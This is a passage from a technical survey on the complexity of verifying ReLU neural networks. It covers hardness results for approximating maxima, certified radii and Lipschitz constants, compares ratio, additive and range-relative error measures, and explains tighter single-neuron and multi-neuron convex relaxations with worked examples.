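The same calculation works for any formula with at least two literals in every clause, whether or not the formula is satisfiable and however many variables it has. Setting all inputs to ½ makes each clause's literals add up to at least 1, so every clause neuron outputs 0, and the triangles again allow every distance to be 0. The relaxation therefore returns U = 1 for all these formulas, so we can't use its bound to determine which are satisfiable.

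That is roughly what we would expect with three literals per clause, since a fast method that separated the two cases would prove P = NP. But satisfiability is easy to decide when clauses have only two literals, because each clause then amounts to two implications. For example, "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. A program can follow chains of these implications in time proportional to the length of the formula. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable implies its own negation and that negation implies the variable. In the four-clause formula, b would have to be both true and false whether a is true or false.

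A fast algorithm therefore computes f* exactly for every SAT network with two literals per clause, while the triangle relaxation is off by an infinite factor on the unsatisfiable ones. A loose bound from one relaxation isn't evidence that the verification problem was hard, because the relaxation may just treat each neuron separately when the problem requires considering several together.

### The published theorems

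The basic version of the general result is that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network over a region with flat sides is NP-hard within any multiplicative factor. Froese and colleagues credit it to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025). Weng and colleagues had already proved inapproximability for networks with an unlimited number of layers.

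The SAT network above has two hidden layers, and one might hope that networks with a single hidden layer escape. They don't. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese and colleagues start from a graph whose edges carry whole-number weights, some positive and some negative. Splitting the nodes into two groups cuts the edges that run between the groups, and the weight of the cut is the sum of their weights. Deciding whether any cut has positive weight is NP-complete. The network has one input per node and computes

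f(x) = Σ w_ij·|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges and ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) supplies each absolute value.

On the box where all inputs lie between 0 and 1, f* equals the largest weight of any cut, if we count the empty cut with weight 0. Setting the inputs to 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for the other makes f equal the weight of that cut, so f* is at least the largest cut weight. To show that f* is no larger, we take any x, draw a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and put the nodes whose inputs exceed it in one group and the rest in the other. The threshold separates nodes i and j with probability |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so the cut's average weight is f(x), and at least one threshold gives a cut that weighs at least f(x).

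Since the weights are whole numbers, f* is either 0 or at least 1. A sound bound with a finite ratio would again distinguish the two cases, this time for a network with one hidden layer.

The smallest interesting case has three nodes and edge weights 1, −1 and −1:

f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| − |x₂ − x₃| − |x₁ − x₃|.

This is never positive, because going from x₁ to x₂ by way of x₃ can't be shorter than going directly, so f* = 0. The triangle relaxation gives U = 1, because when all three inputs are equal, it allows the first absolute value to be 1 and the other two to be 0.

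The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues proves the result even for networks with few inputs, and its construction shows where an unlimited ratio can come from. The construction starts from another NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains one node of each colour such that all k are connected to each other. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Each node has its own whole number, and a spike function rises from 0 to 1 as the input for that node's colour approaches the number, so the value of each input selects a node.

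The numbers come from a set in which every pair has a different sum. If the red nodes are 1 and 2 and the blue nodes are 4 and 8, for example, only the pair 2 and 4 adds up to 6. A second kind of spike function can therefore take the sum of two inputs and equal 1 exactly when that sum matches an existing edge. The network adds up k spikes for the nodes and k(k − 1)/2 for the pairs. If the graph contains the required group, the total reaches its full value at some input. If not, at every input at least one spike is zero, so the total stays at least 1 below that value.

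For ten colours, the maximum is therefore either 55 or at most 54. At this stage the construction rules out only ratios below 55/54, because a bound that might be 2% too high cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. Subtracting 54 from the output and passing the result through a final ReLU makes the maximum either 1 or 0, so a bound with any finite ratio would distinguish them. The subtraction leaves the differences between outputs unchanged and makes the network no harder to analyse, so the theorem's strength comes largely from how sensitive a ratio is to the position of zero.

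For networks with more hidden layers, the same paper simulates Boolean formulas directly, using neurons that compute "and" and "or". It calls this conceptually much simpler than the case of one hidden layer.

### Short proofs of tight bounds

Some users would wait a week for a good bound if it came with a proof that anyone could check quickly. Does every network have such a proof, however long it takes to find?

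Suppose that for some finite ρ, every network with f* ≥ 0 has a bound U between f* and ρf*, and a proof of f* ≤ U whose length is polynomial in the size of the network and which a computer can check in polynomial time. The SAT network of an unsatisfiable formula has f* = 0, so U = 0, and the proof shows that f is never positive. Since f would be 1 at any satisfying assignment, this is also a short, checkable proof that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

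Every unsatisfiable formula would have a proof of this kind, so unsatisfiability would be in NP. Since unsatisfiability is as hard as any problem in coNP, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to be different. Assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make all three classes equal, while nobody has ruled out that NP and coNP are equal and P is smaller.

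If the classes do differ, then in any proof format the field adopts, some networks have no short proof of any bound within the promised ratio. More computing time doesn't help with those networks, because every such proof is long. A complete verifier can still find their exact maximum by splitting the problem into cases, but its record of the cases would sometimes be too long to check in polynomial time.

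Refuting a property is different, since an input that violates it is a short proof. The rules of the annual verification competition reflect this. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) remark in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that the earlier hardness proofs by Katz's and Weng's groups were about finding bugs, and they set out to classify verification itself. They study networks whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, and consider the task of estimating the lowest and highest output to within a given tolerance. With a tolerance of ½ the task is trivial, because ½ is an acceptable estimate for both. They prove that with any smaller tolerance the task is strictly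 harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP.

The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, so replacing the ReLU does not avoid the problem. It holds for any activation function that can be used to build a curve that rises and levels off at both ends. For the ReLU, that curve is ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which is 0 up to x = −1, climbs to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Scaling up the input makes the climb as steep as desired, so the curve approximates a step from 0 to 1. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, a step applied to X + Y − 1.5 computes "X and Y", a step applied to X + Y − 0.5 computes "X or Y", and 1 − X computes "not X". These operations can be combined to compute any logical formula.

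### What worst-case hardness leaves open

For every fast sound verifier and every ratio, there is a network on which the verifier's bound is more than that ratio times the true maximum. The choice of network must depend on the verifier, because for any single network, somebody could write a fast verifier that stores that network's true maximum in a table. For example, the triangle relaxation gives a loose bound on the network with duplicated neurons, but a verifier that merges duplicates first avoids this problem. The triangle relaxation is also loose on the four-clause network, but a verifier that recognised such networks and followed the implications would compute the maximum exactly.

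If a verifier exceeded the ratio on only finitely many networks, its developers could store the maxima for those networks in a table and meet the ratio on every network. So unless P = NP, every efficient verifier exceeds the ratio on infinitely many networks. These failures could still be extremely rare among networks of any given size. The theorems don't identify the networks where a verifier fails, except to imply that some of them are SAT networks.

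A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in many practical cases. SAT is the standard example of a hard problem, yet solvers routinely settle large formulas that come from checking computer chips.

The argument against a large ratio still works when the weights of the SAT networks cancel only approximately, which answers the objection that exact cancellation makes these networks artificial. If every weight changes by at most a small amount ε, the output changes by at most about Cε, where C grows polynomially with the size of the formula. The maximum is then either close to 1 or at most about Cε, so an efficient bound still can't promise any ratio up to roughly 1/(Cε). Soltanalian's theorem on random noise concerns only the exact question and doesn't give a ratio.

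None of these proofs shows whether the bounds are loose on trained networks. A classifier's weights come from data and gradient descent, not from a formula as in a SAT network, so training a digit classifier seems unlikely to produce a disguised hard formula. But bounds can be loose without one, as the duplicated neurons show. A trained network may well contain pairs of neurons that nearly cancel, and no theorem here rules that out.

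The ratio for a particular network therefore has to be measured. Weng and colleagues found factors of 2.5 to 3, far below the unlimited ratios above, but they tested very small networks, so these factors can't be assumed to hold for a network with thousands of neurons per layer.

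## Choosing how to measure the error: ratio, difference or share of the range

The proofs against a guaranteed ratio all use networks whose true maximum is zero or can be moved close to it, where even a small excess in U makes the ratio enormous. Unless P = NP, a fast verifier also cannot guarantee on every network that its bound is at most 0.1 too high, or that the gap is at most a tenth of the distance between the network's smallest and largest outputs. Even so, a bound that looks good by one measure can look terrible by another.

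### One bound measured three ways

On the two-neuron network f = ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, linear bound propagation gives an upper bound U = 3. The true maximum f* is 2 and the smallest output is 0. The multiplicative ratio U/f* is 1.5, and the additive error U − f* is 1. The range-relative error divides the additive error by the difference between the largest and smallest outputs, which gives 1/2.

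Shifting or rescaling the output does not affect how well the verifier handled the two neurons, because f* and U shift or scale together.

| Change to the output | Smallest output | f* | U | Ratio | Difference | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| subtract 1.99 | −1.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 | 1 | 0.5 |
| add 98 | 98 | 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
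| multiply by 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

Users subtract 1.99 from the output to check whether it ever exceeds 1.99, so the second row is an ordinary query. Its ratio of 101 mostly reflects how close 1.99 is to the true maximum. Adding a suitable constant to the output can produce any ratio above 1 from the same gap.

The ratio is meaningless for true properties, because f* is zero or negative. With a limit of 2.5, the violation score has f* = −0.5 and U = 0.5, so the ratio is −1. With a limit of 4, f* = −2 and U = −1, so the ratio is 0.5. That looks better than the ratio of 1 for an exact bound, although the bound is as loose as before. Users mostly run verifiers hoping to prove true properties, so the ratio of violation scores fails in the cases they care about most.

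The difference, U − f*, directly determines the verdict. A verifier proves the property when U ≤ 0, that is, exactly when the difference is no larger than −f*, the margin by which the property holds. In the example the difference is 1. A limit of 2.5 leaves a margin of 0.5, so the verdict is "unknown", while a limit of 4 leaves a margin of 2, so the proof succeeds.

But a difference depends on the scale of the classifier's scores, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by 1,000 turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 1,000 without changing any prediction or verdict. A reported gap of 1 therefore means little unless the reader also knows the margin or the usual size of the scores.

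Neither change affects the range-relative error, but an irrelevant input can make it look small. Suppose we add a third input t, between 0 and 1, to the two-neuron network and subtract 998t from the output. The maximum is still 2, at t = 0, and linear bound propagation still gives 3, but the minimum is now −998. The range grows to 1,000, so the error falls from 1/2 to 1/1,000, even though the gap and the verdicts are unchanged. The range-relative error is also undefined when the output is constant, as it is when two identical neurons cancel. Computing it exactly requires the minimum as well as the maximum, and the minimum is just as hard to find.

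If we shift the output so that its minimum is 0, the ratio U/f* equals 1 plus the range-relative error. The two-neuron network already has minimum 0, so its ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a range-relative error of 0.5.

### Why ratios suit distances

The zero of a certified radius doesn't depend on convention, because radius 0 means that the input doesn't change. Expressing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies both the true radius r₀ and the certified radius r by 255, so r₀/r stays the same. Multiplying the violation score by a positive constant changes neither radius, because the same inputs violate the property.

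Take boxes centred at the origin and require the two-neuron output to stay at or below some positive limit c. The true radius is c/2 and linear bound propagation certifies c/3, so the ratio is 1.5 for every c. (It is constant here because neither neuron adds a constant to its weighted sum. In most networks the ratio varies with the limit.)

Weng and colleagues define the approximation ratio as α = r₀/r, where r is the certified radius. They want a guarantee that α is close to 1, because the user would then know that r₀ is at most α times the certified radius. With a guaranteed α of 2, for instance, a certified radius of 0.03 would also prove that some violating input lies within about 0.06. A lower bound with a guaranteed ratio therefore gives an upper bound with the same ratio, and vice versa, so the two are equally hard to compute.

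The ratio of radii still fails if x₀ lies on the boundary of the violating region, because r₀ is then 0, or if no input violates the property, because r₀ is then infinite.

### What difference a fast method can guarantee

If outputs can be arbitrarily large, no fast verifier can guarantee a bound within a fixed difference of the true maximum, unless P = NP. The SAT network, built from a logical formula, has a maximum of 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying its output by a million changes the maximum to a million or 0. A sound bound that was always less than a million too high would be at least a million in the first case and below a million in the second, and so would decide SAT.

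An additive guarantee therefore needs a fixed output scale. Wang and colleagues take networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. For these networks, estimating the smallest and largest output to within δ is trivial when δ ≥ ½ and both NP-hard and coNP-hard for every smaller δ.

Their NP-hardness proof uses a network with three stages of steep, step-like functions:

- The first stage turns a literal's value into a number between 0.5 and 0.6 if the value is at least 0.7, and into a number between −0.2 and −0.1 if it is at most 0.6. The three numbers for a clause then add up to at least 0.1 if one literal is clearly true, and to at most −0.3 if none is.
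- With k clauses, the second stage turns a sum of at least 0.1 into something between 1/(2k) and 1/k, and a sum of at most 0 into −1 or less. If all clauses hold, the total is at least ½. A single failed clause makes the total negative, because the other k − 1 clauses contribute less than 1 between them.
- The last stage turns a total of at least ½ into an output above ½ + δ, and a total of at most 0 into an output below ½ − δ.

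The maximum is therefore above ½ + δ if the formula is satisfiable and below ½ − δ if it is not, so an estimate of the maximum to within δ is enough to determine satisfiability. Making the last stage steeper moves the maximum closer to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second, so the argument works for every δ below ½.

This theorem concerns estimates, which may be too high or too low. A sound verifier's U is never too low, and for sound bounds the threshold is 1 instead of ½. This follows from the SAT network. Suppose a sound polynomial-time verifier guarantees U ≤ f* + ε on every network with outputs between 0 and 1, for some ε < 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, f* = 0 and so U ≤ ε < 1. If it is satisfiable, f* = 1 and soundness means U ≥ 1. Checking whether U < 1 would therefore decide SAT in polynomial time.

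The bound U = 1 is always valid for such networks, and its error is at most 1. So unless P = NP, no efficient sound verifier can guarantee an error even slightly smaller than a program that always prints 1. An efficient verifier can still do much better on particular networks.

The two thresholds differ because the answer ½ is within ½ of the true maximum whether that maximum is 0 or 1, but it is not a sound bound if the maximum is 1. Adding δ to an estimate accurate to within δ gives a sound bound at most 2δ too high. Subtracting ε/2 from a sound bound at most ε too high gives an estimate accurate to within ε/2. An estimate with tolerance ½ therefore corresponds to a sound bound with error 1, and the result for sound bounds also follows from Wang and colleagues' proof.

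### Additive hardness in very narrow networks

The SAT network has one input per variable and a neuron for every clause, so it doesn't settle whether much narrower networks allow a useful additive guarantee. In October 2026, Bournez and colleagues published a result for networks with three neurons per layer and a single number as input.

They encode a whole assignment in that number by writing it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, the four assignments become 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Using only these digits leaves gaps between the codes, which a ReLU network needs because its output is continuous. The network reads the digits one at a time, checks each clause, and outputs the number of clauses the assignment fails to satisfy.

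Johan Håstad proved that, for any small fixed η > 0, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a share 7/8 + η of the clauses. For these two kinds of formula, the network's smallest output is therefore either 0 or at least (1/8 − η)m, where m is the number of clauses. Bournez and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest output with an additive error below (1/16 − η)m. For 800 clauses, that is an error of nearly 50.

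Their result is about a minimum, but negating the output turns it into one about a maximum. The eighth becomes a sixteenth for the same reason that 1 becomes ½ above, which is that an estimate can lie halfway between the two cases. A sound one-sided bound can't lie there, so the same proof rules out a guaranteed error below (1/8 − η)m for such a bound.

This result covers only the minimum over the 2ⁿ numbers that encode assignments to n variables, whereas a verifier normally has to cover a whole interval. Bournez and colleagues prove the same gap for all inputs between 0 and 1, but with four neurons per layer. The extra neuron carries a penalty for numbers that are not close to a valid code. It is not yet known whether three neurons are enough on the whole interval.

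The fraction 1/8 comes from counting failed clauses, and a different output makes a larger error unavoidable for such networks. Elsewhere in the paper, the output is ReLU(1 − number of failed clauses), still with three neurons per layer. Its maximum over the encoded inputs is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. By the same argument as before, no efficient sound bound can guarantee an error below 1, even for networks this narrow.

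### No guaranteed share of the range either

The range-relative error is a ratio measured from the smallest output, so it should be as hard to guarantee as the ratio. The SAT network confirms this, but it needs one modification because its output is 0 everywhere for an unsatisfiable formula, which makes the range 0 and the error undefined.

To avoid that, we add an unrelated input t between 0 and 1 and use f(x) − t as the output. For an unsatisfiable formula, the output runs from −1 to 0, so the maximum is 0 and the range is 1. For a satisfiable formula, the maximum is 1, reached at a satisfying assignment with t = 0. Suppose an efficient sound verifier guaranteed a gap of at most θ times the range, for some θ below 1. Then U would be at most θ for unsatisfiable formulas and at least 1 for satisfiable ones, so the verifier would decide SAT.

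Shrinking the new term gives a stronger result. If we subtract t/100 instead of t, the range for an unsatisfiable formula is only 0.01. A guarantee that the gap never exceeds 50 times the range would still force U to be at most 0.5, while a satisfiable formula still needs U ≥ 1. A smaller multiple of t defeats any larger guarantee. So unless P = NP, no efficient sound verifier can promise any finite range-relative error on all networks. (Like the threshold of 1 for sound bounds, this is our own derivation from the SAT network, not a theorem taken from the papers.)

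### The logarithmic theorem for radii

The earliest of these results about radii comes from Weng and colleagues in 2018. They measure distance in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all inputs, whereas the box distance takes the largest single change. Changing three pixels by 0.1 each is a distance of 0.3 in ℓ₁ and 0.1 in the box distance.

Their problem starts from a ReLU network F with n hidden neurons and an input x with F(x) ≤ 0. The exact version is to decide whether some y within ℓ₁ distance r of x has F(y) > 0. In the approximate version with ratio α > 1, an algorithm only has to distinguish the case where such a y lies within distance r from the case where none lies within distance αr. If the nearest such y is farther than r but within αr, either answer is allowed.

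The theorem is that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The abstract gives the more concrete ratio of 0.99 ln n. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, and for a million, about 13.8. These numbers only illustrate the growth, since the theorem describes what happens as networks get larger and sets no limit for any particular size.

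The proof encodes set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. The more sets the smallest cover needs, the further away the nearest violating input is.

In that proof, n is the number of elements to cover, although the theorem uses n for the number of neurons. The network has more than n neurons because it also needs some for the sets and for computing maxima and minima. If the number of neurons grows as a fixed power of n, its logarithm is a fixed multiple of ln n, so the unavoidable ratio still grows logarithmically with the size of the network, but with a smaller constant than the theorem suggests.

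Weng and colleagues also give a version under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If so, then for some fixed c between 0 and 1, no algorithm achieves the ratio in time 2^{o(n^c)}, where o(n^c) means anything that grows more slowly than n^c. This rules out many algorithms that are far slower than polynomial time.

The theorem alone does not rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a ratio of √n. We can rule it out with the SAT network by reusing the construction for box radii. This construction is centred at the point where every input is ½, clips the inputs, and adds a term that becomes positive only when x₁ is more than R away from ½. With v variables, a satisfying corner lies at ℓ₁ distance v/2, so r₀ is at most v/2 for a satisfiable formula, while r₀ = R for an unsatisfiable one. If a verifier guaranteed some ratio ρ, we could set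 R = ρv. It would then certify a radius of at least v for unsatisfiable formulas and at most v/2 for satisfiable ones, which would decide SAT.

So the logarithm reflects what we can prove with the set-cover construction, and guaranteeing a ratio of √n is also impossible. One advantage of that construction is that it produces the large ratio without a second violating region placed far away.

### Lipschitz constants

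Some certificates bound how fast the output can change instead of bounding the output directly. The local Lipschitz constant L of f on a region is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| divided by the distance between x and y, over all pairs of different points in the region. Within distance r of x₀, f can rise by at most Lr, so if we know L, we can use U = f(x₀) + Lr as a sound upper bound.

On the two-neuron network with box distance, L is 2. The output at the origin is 0, so on the box of radius 1 around it this gives U = 2, which is exact. A quick way to bound L is to multiply the largest amplification of each layer. Each hidden neuron can change by at most twice the distance the input moves, and the output can change by at most twice the largest change in a hidden neuron, so the product is 4. This gives U = 4, which is no better than the interval bound.

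If the output must stay at or below 1, the certified radius is 1/L. The exact constant certifies the true radius of ½, and the product of 4 certifies ¼. Overestimating L by some factor divides the certified radius by the same factor. The ratio suits Lipschitz constants for the same reason it suits radii. Adding a constant to f doesn't change L, and L = 0 always means f is constant on the region.

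Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, show that an efficient algorithm can't guarantee a good ratio here either. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates L within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, when distance is either ℓ₁ or box distance. With d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, d^(1−c) is about 4,000. The hardness comes from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them. In the theorem, d is the number of inputs, but the text just before it defines d as the encoding size of the network, meaning the length of its full description. The second reading gives a stronger result, because the description is at least as long as the list of inputs and the factor ruled out is therefore at least as large.

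The SAT network again gives a quick proof that no constant factor is possible. For an unsatisfiable formula, f is 0 on the whole box, so L = 0. For a satisfiable formula with at least two variables, f is 1 at a satisfying corner and 0 at the centre, which is ½ away in box distance, so L is at least 2. Adding 0.001x₁ to the output avoids the zero by making L 0.001 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least 1.999 for a satisfiable one. A smaller multiple of x₁ rules out larger factors. This argument needs only P ≠ NP, a weaker assumption than the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

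The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues credits Jordan and Dimakis and an earlier paper with the result that constant-factor approximation is hard for networks with two hidden layers. It extends the result to deeper networks and shows that the problem remains hard even with few inputs. For a single hidden layer, it proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for every ℓₚ distance. It also identifies an exception for ℓ₁ distance, where a polynomial-time algorithm computes the constant if the weights after the first layer are never negative, which makes the network a convex function of its input. The two-neuron network belongs to this class.

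### The results side by side

Every result in the table concerns the worst case over all networks of the stated kind.

| Quantity | Error measure | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum f* | ratio U/f* | no finite ratio (Froese and colleagues) | P ≠ NP |
| Smallest and largest output, outputs in [0,1] | difference, too high or too low | trivial for δ ≥ ½, hard for every δ < ½ (Wang and colleagues) | P ≠ NP |
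| Sound bound U, outputs in [0,1] | difference U − f* | U = 1 has error at most 1, and no smaller error can be guaranteed (derived from the SAT network) | P ≠ NP |
| Sound bound U | share of the range | no finite share (derived from the SAT network) | P ≠ NP |
| Smallest output, three neurons per layer, encoded inputs only | difference, too high or too low | no error below (1/16 − η)m for m clauses (Bournez and colleagues) | P ≠ NP |
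| Radius r₀ in ℓ₁ distance | ratio r₀/r | no ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n in polynomial time (Weng and colleagues) | P ≠ NP |
| Radius r₀ in ℓ₁ distance | ratio r₀/r | the same ratio is impossible in time 2^{o(n^c)} for some fixed c (Weng and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Radius r₀ in ℓ₁ or box distance | ratio r₀/r | no finite ratio (derived from the SAT network) | P ≠ NP |
| Local Lipschitz constant, ℓ₁ or box distance | ratio | no factor of order d^(1−c) for any c > 0 (Jordan and Dimakis) | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
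| Lipschitz constant, two or more hidden layers | ratio | no constant factor (Froese and colleagues) | P ≠ NP |

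## Choosing a tighter relaxation

No fast verifier can guarantee a small error on every network, but a user can often lower U for a given network by using more computation. A relaxation is a region that contains every combination of neuron values the network can produce on X, plus some it can't. U is the largest output anywhere in that region. If we add a constraint that every real run of the network satisfies, the region can only shrink, so U stays valid and may decrease. The main options differ in how many inputs and neurons a single constraint can involve, and larger numbers require more computation.

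### Up to the limit of the triangles

Optimising the slopes of linear bounds, as α-CROWN does, takes the least compute. It uses one lower line, y ≥ αz, for each unstable neuron. The full triangle program uses both lower sides of the triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, but with the same intervals it gives the same bound as the best slopes. Both methods allow points inside the triangle that are not on the ReLU's graph. As a result, both give an upper bound of U = 3 on the two-neuron network f = ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, where the true maximum is f* = 2.

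In 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* tested whether the triangle bound is good on trained networks when it is computed as well as possible. Working layer by layer, the researchers solved two linear programs per neuron, one for each end of its interval, and then a final program for the output. This took around 100 million small jobs on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, or more than 22 CPU-years. They tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary training, adversarial training, and training that used a linear relaxation in its loss function.

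One measure was the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as given or after some change within the radius. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, certificates give an upper bound, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit gives both. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training and radius | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast linear bound |
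|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| with the relaxation, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved that at least 65.6% of the images are robust, while the best triangle bound certified only 38.4%. So at least 27% of the images are robust but can't be certified with the triangle relaxation, and this figure doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. Solving the triangle program optimally certified only about 10 percentage points more than fast linear bounds did. The gap nearly closed only for the network trained with the relaxation.

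For every network tested on CIFAR-10, the certified radii were 1.5 to 2 times smaller than the distances at which the attack succeeded, although the comparison used only ten images.

The paper correctly calls this relaxation "optimal", but the word is easy to misread. Each triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU over its input range, and the solver finds the exact maximum over all the triangles together, but neither fact limits how far U can be from f*. When a tool's documentation calls a bound optimal, users need to know which relaxation it is optimal for.

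Switching to a different algorithm doesn't by itself get around this limit. Some verifiers keep the ReLUs exact but let the solver violate the network's equations for a penalty, then search for the penalties that give the lowest valid bound. The same paper proves that, for ReLU networks with the same intervals, the best penalties give exactly the triangle program's bound.

### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

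The triangle depends only on a neuron's weighted sum z, not on the individual inputs that produced it. For y₁ = ReLU(x₁+x₂), the inputs (1, 0) and (½, ½) both give z = 1, so the triangle allows y₁ = 1.5 at both.

But x₁ is at most 1, so x₁+x₂ is at most 1+x₂. Since 1+x₂ is never negative on the box, y₁ ≤ 1+x₂ there. This limits y₁ to 1 at (1, 0). The same reasoning gives y₂ ≤ 1−x₂. Adding the two gives f ≤ 2, which is exact. Relaxing both neurons together or splitting the box also brings the bound below 3, but neither is necessary if a constraint can include x₁ and x₂ separately.

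Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the complete list of such constraints for a neuron y = ReLU(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b) whose inputs lie in a box. Let mᵢ be the value of input i that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and Mᵢ the value that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let s(I) be the weighted sum, including b, when the inputs in I are at mᵢ and the others at Mᵢ. For an unstable neuron, every set I with s(I) ≥ 0 and every further input h that would make the sum negative give one upper bound:

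y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) + s(I)·(x_h − m_h)/(M_h − m_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, these bounds describe the smallest convex region for one neuron over a box of inputs.

A neuron with 20 inputs can have up to 1,847,560 of these upper bounds, but a program doesn't need to list them all, because it can quickly find the one that a given point violates most. It sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from mᵢ towards Mᵢ, and adds them to I in that order until it reaches one that would make s(I) negative. That input is h. For y₁ at the point (1, 0), x₂ is halfway and x₁ is all the way, so x₂ comes first. Adding x₂ leaves s(I) = 0, and adding x₁ as well would give −2. So I contains only x₂, and the formula gives y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1, the constraint we found by hand. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a version that needs no sorting and runs in time proportional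 to the number of inputs.

The improvement over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half of them are 1 and half are −1. The sum is 0, but the triangle allows outputs as high as 50. The new constraints allow only the correct output, 0, because this input is a corner of the box.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two polynomial-time verifiers from these constraints, one using linear programming and the other using bound propagation. They report that even the propagation method verified more than the full triangle program, which was supposed to be the limit for fast methods.

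To make the stronger linear program practical on larger networks, *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) introduces a solver that searches over weights on the constraints instead of over neuron values. In the two-neuron example, giving weight ½ each to y₁ ≤ 1+x₁ and y₁ ≤ 1+x₂ produces the triangle's upper line, (x₁+x₂)/2 + 1. Moving all the weight to the constraint with x₂, and doing the same for the other neuron, lowers U from 3 to 2. Every choice of non-negative weights gives a valid bound, so the user can stop the search at any time. A solver that searches for the best point in the region could stop early at a point with output 1.9, which is below f* = 2 and so isn't a valid upper bound.

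De Palma and colleagues describe two solvers and report better bounds than general-purpose solvers in about a tenth of the time. Active Set starts with the triangle constraints and repeatedly adds weights for the constraints that the current solution violates most, so its memory use grows with the number of constraints it adds. Saddle Point uses memory proportional to the size of the network but searches a restricted set of weights, so its bound may be looser.

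They also warn against dropping the intervals [l, u] for z. The new constraints use only the ranges of the previous layer's outputs, which alone may imply a much wider interval for z than backward substitution gives. Without the narrower interval, the result can be looser than the triangle program, so a verifier should keep both kinds of constraint.

### Relaxing several neurons together

These constraints still concern one neuron at a time. They don't help with the two neurons of ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x), where x lies between −1 and 1 and the triangles give U = 1 instead of 0. Each neuron has a single input, so relaxing it over its inputs gives the triangle again. The missing constraint is y₁ = y₂, which involves both neurons.

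A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the inputs and outputs of a group of neurons in one convex region. If the group has k unstable neurons, that region may have to cover 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so practical tools keep the groups small or approximate the region.

Grouping neurons helps only if the relaxation also limits the combinations of their inputs. In the two-neuron example, z₁ = x₁+x₂ and z₂ = x₁−x₂ each range over [−2, 2], but |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2. This limit gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, the exact bound. If the relaxation uses only the two separate intervals, it allows z₁ = z₂ = 2, and the smallest joint region is the two triangles combined. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proves the same result for any layer in which each neuron's output depends only on its own z.

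The tightness of the bound also depends on which neurons are grouped. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁−x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives U = 1.5, although the maximum is 1. A method that groups only unstable neurons can't improve on this, because the network has only one unstable neuron. If the group also includes the stable neuron that carries x₂ forward, the relaxation contains the constraint ReLU(x₁−x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound.

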